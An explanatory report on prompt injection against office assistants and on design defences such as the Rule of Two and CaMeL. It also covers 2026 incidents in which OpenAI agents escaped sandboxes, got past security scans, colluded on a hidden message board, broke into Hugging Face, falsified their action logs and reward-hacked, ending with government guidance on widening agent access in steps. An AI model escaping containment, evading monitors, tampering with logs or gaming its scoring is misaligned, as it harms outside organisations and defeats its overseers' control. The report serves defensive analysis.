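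Aim found the flaw in January 2025, after studying how Copilot worked for about three months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair before the June disclosure. Gruss said five months was very long for such a fix and attributed the delay partly to how new the problem was, which Aim had to explain to several Microsoft teams. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, but they also could not patch the flaw themselves before Microsoft finished the repair.

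### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the email to be summarised as a single sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates the instructions the model should follow from the text it should only work on, so the model has to judge which is which from the text itself. Gruss describes the "basic design flaw" as using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

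The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but language models have no dependable equivalent. Developers also can't train a model to ignore instructions in ordinary language, because it has to follow them to be useful. Copilot was therefore an easily confused deputy that could use the employee's permissions on a stranger's behalf.

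Training, warnings in the prompt and filters all make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of hostile messages, and each has the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could do this. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

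The same difficulty appears in a commercial product, Copilot for Word. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which a hostile document made Copilot halve every financial figure in a draft without telling the user. The finished draft could then cause the same error in a later one. Microsoft blocked the wording Måløy had reported and moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5, but when he changed the wording, the attack worked again, even on GPT-5.6. It still worked when he published his findings on July 28, 2026, 144 days after his first report. There were no reports of its use against real companies.

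### The lethal trifecta

Since the model itself may be fooled, the next question is what a fooled model can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies a combination of three properties that lets an outsider steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

Copilot had all three: it could open the employee's files, it read mail from strangers, and the researchers found a way to get data out. An assistant with only two of these would have been much safer. If it couldn't send data out, it might still follow a planted instruction, but the outsider would receive nothing. If it had no private data, there would be nothing worth stealing, and if it read no untrusted content, it would never see the instruction.

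Exposure to untrusted content is easy to overlook because it seldom appears on a list of permissions. When an administrator lets an assistant read a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. Users can also create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, and Willison warns that no single vendor can protect them in that case.

Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. Microsoft's defences include fixed blocks on known methods of extracting data, as well as detection tools and requests for user consent (Microsoft, 2025). The blocks work even when the model is fooled, but only against methods someone has anticipated. Every new feature that can contact another system may add another route to find and block. In December 2026 the EchoLeak researchers, by then at Cato AI Labs, disclosed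 three more zero-click flaws in Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each let confidential data out by a different route, and Microsoft's injection filters failed to prevent the attacks. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

### Meta's Rule of Two

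Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

A new session starts with an empty context, so text from the old one cannot influence it. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

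The words "changes state" make the rule broader than the trifecta, which covers only theft. An agent that deletes records on a stranger's instruction does damage without sending anything out. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Meta warns that a user may approve a request without reading it, and that the rule does not protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions. It also ranks misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of an injection. Måløy's demonstration casts doubt on that ranking. An assistant that reads outside documents and private accounts, and can only show its user a draft, satisfies the rule, but a draft with every figure halved could lead a company to a very expensive decision.

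### Google DeepMind's CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", restricts what untrusted text can influence. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal for a design with two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work but never receives the contents of emails or files. A quarantined model reads those contents but has no tools.

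The separation prevents a hostile email from adding steps to the plan, but it leaves a gap. Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap in his own design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If the plan calls for an address from an email, the quarantined model has to find it, and planted text can make that model return the wrong one. The assistant then carries out the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

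CaMeL closes this gap with ordinary software. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and an interpreter runs the program one step at a time. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. An address taken from an outsider's email stays marked as such wherever the program uses it. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a written policy and allows or refuses the action. The check does not depend on either model detecting the attack.

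In early tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes tool-using agents to prompt injections, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was substantially more secure than filtering the available tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". After *The Attacker Moves Second*, a benchmark score alone would be weak evidence of security. CaMeL's design is better evidence, because more persuasive text does not change what the interpreter permits.

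That protection is only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. Strict policies also produce many requests for approval, and people who see too many begin to approve them all. The DeepMind researchers say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. The design also fits some useful tasks badly, such as "Deal with whatever the suppliers have asked for this morning", which is hard to plan without reading the suppliers' emails.

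### Defences in 2026

By May 2026, a related design had reached a commercial toolkit. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, an experimental feature for developers who build their own agents. FIDES labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is. When an agent combines several pieces, the result takes the most restrictive labels. For instance, FIDES can block a tool for posting public comments once the agent has read a private file.

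If the developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which removes the protection without warning. Once untrusted text enters the agent's context, FIDES also treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text. This can block harmless work or send it to a person for approval.

Researchers have continued to extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to groups of agents that exchange messages, and predicts that it will reduce their usefulness less as models become better at planning and writing code. *CaMeLoT* adds formal checks on the system's behaviour. The ReLeak findings suggest that research had not yet made a widely used office assistant safe. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed.

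### One office task under both designs

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send Bob, a customer, the document he requested in his last email. The assistant has to read mail from outside the company, open a private file and send a message, so the task involves all three of Meta's properties. Suppose also that the email contains a planted instruction to send company documents to a stranger.

The simplest way to follow the Rule of Two is to let the assistant prepare the message and have the employee approve it. The table compares this with CaMeL.

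| Step | Rule of Two, with approval before sending | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | The planted text can change the plan | Blocks the change, because the planner never sees the email |
| Find Bob's address and the document's name | The planted text can change either | The planted text can change either, but the interpreter records that both came from the email |
| Open the document | The assistant may open the wrong file | The assistant may open the wrong file, but the interpreter records who may read it |
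| Send the message | Blocks sending until the employee approves | Blocks sending if the policy does not trust the address or the recipient may not read the file |

Meta's rule could also block the attack earlier by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, so that a stranger's email never reaches the model. That would not help if Bob were a trusted sender and somebody had taken over his account. Removing the assistant's access to private files would also protect them, but it could then no longer do the job.

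Under the first design, an assistant that sends 50 documents on each of 250 working days needs the employee's approval 12,500 times a year. If nine in ten documents go to known recipients with permission to read them, CaMeL can send those without approval and request it only for the other 1,250. The employee is more likely to read 1,250 requests than 12,500, though even experts have lapses. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

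CaMeL can still send Bob the wrong document if the planted text causes it to select one that he has permission to read. That is a nuisance, but it doesn't send anything to the stranger.

### Trust in the model and trust in its inputs

EchoLeak did not depend on misalignment, and a score of zero on the blackmail test would not have shown whether a stranger could mislead the model. US agencies exclude prompt injection from their definition of a control incident because someone instructed the agent, but a company that loses its contracts suffers the same harm either way.

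Signing the assistant in correctly does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish what an agent is authorized to do, and advises security teams to verify whom it is acting for.

A trustworthy model can therefore still be an insider risk, because the risk also depends on who can put text in front of it. Evidence about the model's character is only part of what a company needs when deciding whether to give it access. The company might reasonably give a model access to its contracts while the model reads only files that staff have checked, and remove that access when the same model starts to read mail from strangers.

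## How OpenAI withdrew and restored its agents' access in 2026

EchoLeak depended on an outsider misleading the assistant. In 2026, agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went beyond their scope several times without outside help. OpenAI withdrew access after the most serious cases and later restored some of it. It also published long accounts of the incidents, which include much of the evidence behind its decisions.

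### The long-horizon model

The earliest case involved a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) credits it with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to the model, monitored its use, and ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts what a program can reach.

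In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries cited it.

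The leak did little harm, but it resembles a prompt injection without an attacker. The model read text written for other people and let it override the operator's instruction.

In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to get those solutions from the servers that ran the test. When a security scan blocked the attempt, the model found a way past the scan. It told the user what it was doing and why. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable-looking steps can produce a result nobody would approve.

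OpenAI then paused internal use of the model. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which the model had done poorly. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. The user can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

OpenAI had two kinds of evidence for restoring access. First, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

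This evidence is real but limited. OpenAI gives no catch rate or number of sessions, and it acknowledges that a replayed model does not always attempt the same bad action again. The severity ratings also depend partly on luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model logged into other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to enter some that belonged to other employees. It had no good reason to do so. A hospital or bank would probably not consider either case minor.

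An OpenAI employee who posts as roon took the pause as a good sign for safety, since the company had withdrawn a popular system even though doing so set back its own research somewhat. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomed the pause but warned that a developer who repeatedly patches the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The warning applies more to the new tests than to the monitor, because tests made from old failures are good at finding those same failures again. A monitor that assesses where a sequence of actions is heading could in principle catch a new kind of failure, though the replays did not test that.

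### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on July 20, 2026. The same day, its staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could use Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages, and many of them used the same credentials for it. The service could reach the internet on their behalf, which made it a confused deputy.

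The trouble had started two months earlier. The table follows the chronology in the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for each other on the package service during training | No response reported |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team saw some of this at about the same time |
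| June 26 | Gained administrator control of the service | A security alert followed the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover on July 5, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | No alert reported until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20 |
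| July 19 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The decision of June 27 is the clearest example of a failure to act. The monitoring software worked, and responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but they let the test continue. They may have done so because an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test.

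In early July, staff repaired the flaw they had found, reported it to the service's developer, and removed the shared credentials from new work. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents had been communicating, or did not see why it mattered. The repair therefore closed one way out of the sandbox but did not change the agents' behaviour. The agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

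### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and it shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain internal information and then run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

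By July 13, the agents had the kinds of access that an employer would worry about in a human insider. They had downloaded four private code repositories and read some private datasets. They had working credentials for the company's internal messaging service and had shown that they could change its computing infrastructure. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but nobody merged it. Agents also misused an account at another company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

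Nobody had authorised the agents to use any of these systems. They started with insider access at OpenAI and then intruded on other organisations' systems, so Hugging Face suffered much of the damage from permissions that it had not granted and could not have reviewed.

### Coordination among 1,200 agents

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

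OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a new message board that one agent had set up on the package service on July 8. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with stronger safeguards. OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether the persistent model is the long-horizon model from the earlier case.

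The agents developed a division of labour. One gave out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents looked for others with little of their budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group information. The agents also invented signals for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's, although these did not always prevent conflicts.

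Identical copies can fail together, and these agents could also spread failures to each other. Once one agent had found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another had reproduced it, hundreds dropped their other work to join in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% took part. A company that estimated its risk from one agent working alone would have missed most of this behaviour.

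The messages also worked somewhat like prompt injections, because an agent that found the board may have taken strangers' requests for legitimate instructions. But no human had asked for the attack, which makes it a control incident, the term US agencies use for a significant action that an AI system takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's limits.

### Why they did it

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. An ExploitGym task asks an agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve secret data as proof. In some tasks, the flaw cannot be used that way, which the designers did not intend. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that within four hours the agents found a general way to produce the secret data.

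They did not simply submit it, because after reading a paper about the test, they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained the data and fail anyone who had cheated. They spent most of their later work trying to deceive that check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scoring worked, and less often to look for answers.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check. The agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

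The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but in their reasoning they justified joining it as useful to the group. They were also generally inclined to help other agents. Unlike the models in the blackmail experiments, which faced replacement or a conflict with their employer, the agents in ExploitGym had no conflict with OpenAI and were pursuing the ordinary goal of a good score.

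The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in at least 96 of the records, or about 7%, all of it small and easy to spot. The agents aimed to deceive the scoring software and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. Even so, no one is supposed to be able to alter the audit log of their own actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's count unless the two organizations are describing different logs.

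METR's report describes the limits of its investigation in detail. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, which excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found errors in these agents' work and could not rule out deliberate deception. The broad findings are still credible because the messages and records exist and the investigators checked samples by hand, but the finer classifications of motive are less certain.

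### Detection and shutdown

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe.

On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity on the package service. In the five and a half hours before staff began to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. On July 21, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

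OpenAI took about 12 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet, and nine days to connect them with the break-in. Both delays were far too long, because the agents did most of the damage in less than a day. They were still much shorter than the 81-day average for containing an insider incident in the research that CISA cited.

Switching off the agents also took longer than one might expect. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and cut off most network access for similar work. By July 23, it had shut down all known work involving the persistent model's family, and on July 25 it stopped training the model and its derivatives. On July 29, staff found another version still in use and shut it down. An operator needs an up-to-date list of all copies of a model because it can only switch off the ones it knows about.

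Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on June 27, when the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. A one-hour response would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which built up over days, but much too slow to prevent something like the PocketOS deletion.

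OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, but staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the better monitor.

### The proposed cause in training

OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If a model gets the right answer by cheating and the scoring software does not detect it, training strengthens the cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

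In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and received the reward too. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the persistent model, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

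Communication between agents seems to have developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. When the tool was switched off, some learned to collaborate through improvised channels, and training rewarded that too. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The persistent model was also in training while the first message board was active, so its agents may have learned from examples of what they later did.

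Persistence made these habits more dangerous. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had not been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. This suggests that any operator could take the simple precaution of removing impossible tasks or giving the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

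The explanation fits the evidence well, but OpenAI assembled it afterwards from training records. The company has not reported training a second model without the faulty rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears, and METR did not examine training.

OpenAI also argues that its commercial products are safer than the agents in the test. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software that surround its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. This is a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the model. But a 99% reduction, applied equally to the 700 attackers, would still leave seven, and one agent's discovery had drawn in hundreds.

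### The August and September pauses

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It paused the training because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

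OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It wanted to do smaller runs first to see how the models behaved, test the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This condition is stricter than the one for the two-week pause because it covers the models' behavior as well as their surroundings.

In September, despite the new protections, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training and internal use resumed on October 1.

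During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, moving between systems and reaching the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, so the exercise also helped other companies. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access.

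In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI reported no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitoring detecting it. There could still be routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitoring would detect. Detection only helps if somebody responds in time. The result also depends on the agents that did the searching. The resumed training should produce a stronger model, which might find a route that they missed.

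On October 22, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

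By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had found in a review that began after the July incident. Hugging Face was therefore not an isolated case, though some of the activity may have been trivial. Since OpenAI found these cases in past activity, its earlier monitoring had either missed them or not led to a notification.

### What each restoration rested on

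OpenAI could justify restoring access by producing new evidence about how the model behaves, or by putting tighter limits on a model that might behave as before.

| Restoration | New evidence about the model | New limits around it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, before July 20 | Tests based on its failures, then several weeks of limited use | Monitoring of whole sequences of actions, with power to pause them |
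| Cyber tests, July 7 | None reported | Rebuilt package service, no shared credentials for new work |
| Training of models for release, August | Smaller runs and tests, required before the largest run | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Training and internal use, October 1 | None reported | No internet access, repaired software, better monitoring and shutdown |

The long-horizon model is the best example of the first kind, but even in that case the replays tested the monitor more than the model. The several weeks of use are evidence about the model and the monitor together, so they would not support giving the model access without the monitor.

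OpenAI relied mainly on limits for the October 1 restart. That is a reasonable basis for resuming training, since OpenAI cannot collect evidence about a model it has not yet trained. Limits also work even if nobody understands why a model misbehaves. But they have to hold against flaws nobody has found yet, and the July 7 restart failed because they did not. OpenAI prepared better for the October restart by spending 11 days attacking its own defences. Before the July restart, it had spent two days repairing the damage it had noticed.

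As of the August report, OpenAI had not restored the persistent model on either kind of justification. It had moved the model's known copies into restricted storage. OpenAI decides separately for each use whether to restore an affected model, with conditions on the model's network access, instructions, monitoring and review.

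## Government guidance on widening an agent's access in steps

OpenAI set its own conditions for restoring its agents' access, but a company that only uses agents can consult official advice, which is non-binding and contains few numbers. The main document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The six agencies recommend graduated autonomy, which means widening an agent's access and independence in reversible steps, each conditional on evidence. In October, three US agencies published further advice on agents that break their limits, including when to restart them.

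### The procurement agent and the five groups of risk

The agencies divide the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a fictional organisation. In the example for privilege, an agent handles procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off because these actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

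This is another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. In this case, though, the permissions were reviewed only once and stayed in place afterward, and the damage spread further because other agents trusted this one.

The table gives the agencies' example for each of the other four groups and shows how the same problem could affect the procurement agent.

| Risk group | The agencies' example | In the procurement agent |
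|---|---|---|
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permission checks from start-up, so an attacker who controls a scheduling tool reaches accounts, billing and refunds | The agent can still pay a supplier that the company suspended last week |
| Behaviour | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because a user outside the IT group asks it to | The agent splits a large order in two to stay below an approval limit |
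| Structure | Agents keep handing vague tasks to each other until the system strains, then accept each other's invented results | One agent invents a price, and three others build a budget on it |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can establish which one caused it | The buyer, the vendor and the IT department each blame a different agent |

The behaviour group combines two different problems. The patching agent follows an instruction from someone who had no authority to give it. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent given the goal of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. Checking who gave the instruction would stop the first agent but not the second, whose instruction came from its rightful owner.

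The agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which they class as a structural risk. A vendor could therefore win business from the procurement agent by describing its ordering tool in flattering terms, without breaking into any system.

### Low-risk tasks and a separate identity

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make more than 100 recommendations, which they group under design, development, deployment and operation. A company introducing one agent has to work out for itself the order in which to apply them.

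Widening access in steps would start with the choice of task. The agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to consider whether they could abolish a tedious process instead of automating it. The agent in the scenario starts with too risky a task, approving payments on its first day. It could instead compare published prices and draft orders for a human buyer to send, so that a mistake would waste only a few minutes of the buyer's time. Before this stage, the agencies expect organisations to produce a threat model, test the agent in a sandbox and have testers try to make it misbehave.

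They do not define "low-risk". A $200 order for printer paper seems to qualify and a $2 million contract does not, but they give no scale for the cases in between. Sensitivity is just as hard to judge. Vendors' private quotations are commercially confidential, so even an agent that only compares them arguably falls outside the advice.

The agent also needs its own identity, with its own keys, and should not work under a buyer's login. The company keeps a registry of its agents and their roles, and its systems refuse any agent not on it. The agent should receive credentials for privileged actions when it needs them, and they should expire when the job is done. As evidence, the agencies ask at this point for a periodic comparison of the registry with the agents actually running, and for cryptographic proof that each agent runs the expected, unmodified code. The comparison can reveal a forgotten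 copy, like the one OpenAI found after its July shutdown.

The guidance leaves the company to decide how long a short-lived credential should last and how often to make the comparison. The cryptographic proof can show that nobody has replaced the agent's software, but unmodified software can still misbehave.

### Checks, approvals and logs

The organisation in the scenario checked the agent's permissions once. The agencies recommend that a central service outside the agent check its identity and authority at every request, with a fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged action. The company has to write the policy that determines what else the service checks. If the policy only requires that the procurement agent be allowed to approve payments, the attacker's requests all pass. A useful policy would also require the service to check whether the supplier is still approved, whether the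 invoice matches an order and who requested the payment. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission for every use of it, giving the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners require a person's approval for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions these are. The agencies give the examples of resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. For the procurement agent, the obvious additions are contract changes and the first payment to a new bank account.

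For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept approval by several agents, which adds little if the agents are copies of one model. The agencies also don't ask for evidence that the human approvers read the requests. A company could measure how carefully they read by adding a few deliberately wrong invoices to the queue each month and counting how many the approvers stop.

The agent should have no write access to the logs, and a person should have to approve any request to delete one. Several independent monitoring systems should compare the agent's own reports with the system's records. In the scenario, an ordinary log did not help because the attacker acted under the agent's name. The log has to record which tool supplied each request and what information the agent retrieved, as the agencies recommend. They admit that such logs become huge and repetitive, but set no period for keeping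 them and no deadline for reading them.

### Rules for widening and withdrawing access

The agencies advise organisations to evaluate an agent continuously and use the results to decide when to expand or reduce its scope. Organisations can also give an agent a trust score that falls after unusual behaviour, and systems can automatically restrict its permissions when it does something unexpected.

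The guidance sets no thresholds for widening an agent's access, such as how many correct orders justify a higher spending limit or how long a trial should run, and it does not specify who should approve the decision. The agencies also give reasons to doubt the evidence they ask for. They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that minor changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluation methods. They say such gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

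So the agencies make wider access depend on a kind of evidence that they do not trust. Withdrawing access is easier to justify than widening it, because one payment to an unapproved supplier is enough reason to withdraw access, but no single correct payment is enough to widen it. A company can therefore widen access slowly and withdraw it quickly. The table shows one set of rules it might write for the procurement agent, with illustrative numbers.

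| Access | Evidence before granting it | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare public prices and draft orders | Sandbox tests and attempts to mislead the agent | It uses a source or tool outside the approved list |
| Send orders up to $1,000 to approved suppliers | Buyers sent 495 of its last 500 drafts unchanged, and none of the other five was out of scope | It sends any order to an unapproved supplier |
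| Pay invoices that match an order and a delivery record | Six months of orders within scope, and approvers stopped 19 of 20 planted false invoices | It makes any unmatched payment, or the log fails |
| Change contracts or bank details | None: a person always does this | – |

The last row is as much a part of graduated autonomy as the others. Some steps save so little work and could do so much damage that a company never needs to take them.

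### Why reviewing permissions one by one can miss the danger

These rules cover one agent at a time and don't address what several agents could do together. Suppose one agent registers new suppliers and another pays registered suppliers. A reviewer could reasonably approve both agents' permissions, since neither can steal money alone, but together they can pay a supplier that does not exist.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who takes over the trusted agent can affect both. They would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a systematic way to look for risky combinations of permissions, and identifies two things that a review of separate permissions can miss. An agent may be a gatekeeper, with no access to sensitive data but with authority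 to approve someone else's access. An agent's reach also includes whatever it can get other agents to do.

Parisel starts by drawing the organisation as a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, then its branches, divisions and so on down to single files and queues. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest unit that contains both:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of that unit, counting the top as 0, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Each extra level divides the distance by four. With F at 1.75, two resources in different parts of the finance division (D = 2) are 0.055 apart. A finance resource and an engineering resource, which share only the operations branch (D = 1), are 0.219 apart. Resources that share only the top of the tree are 0.875 apart.

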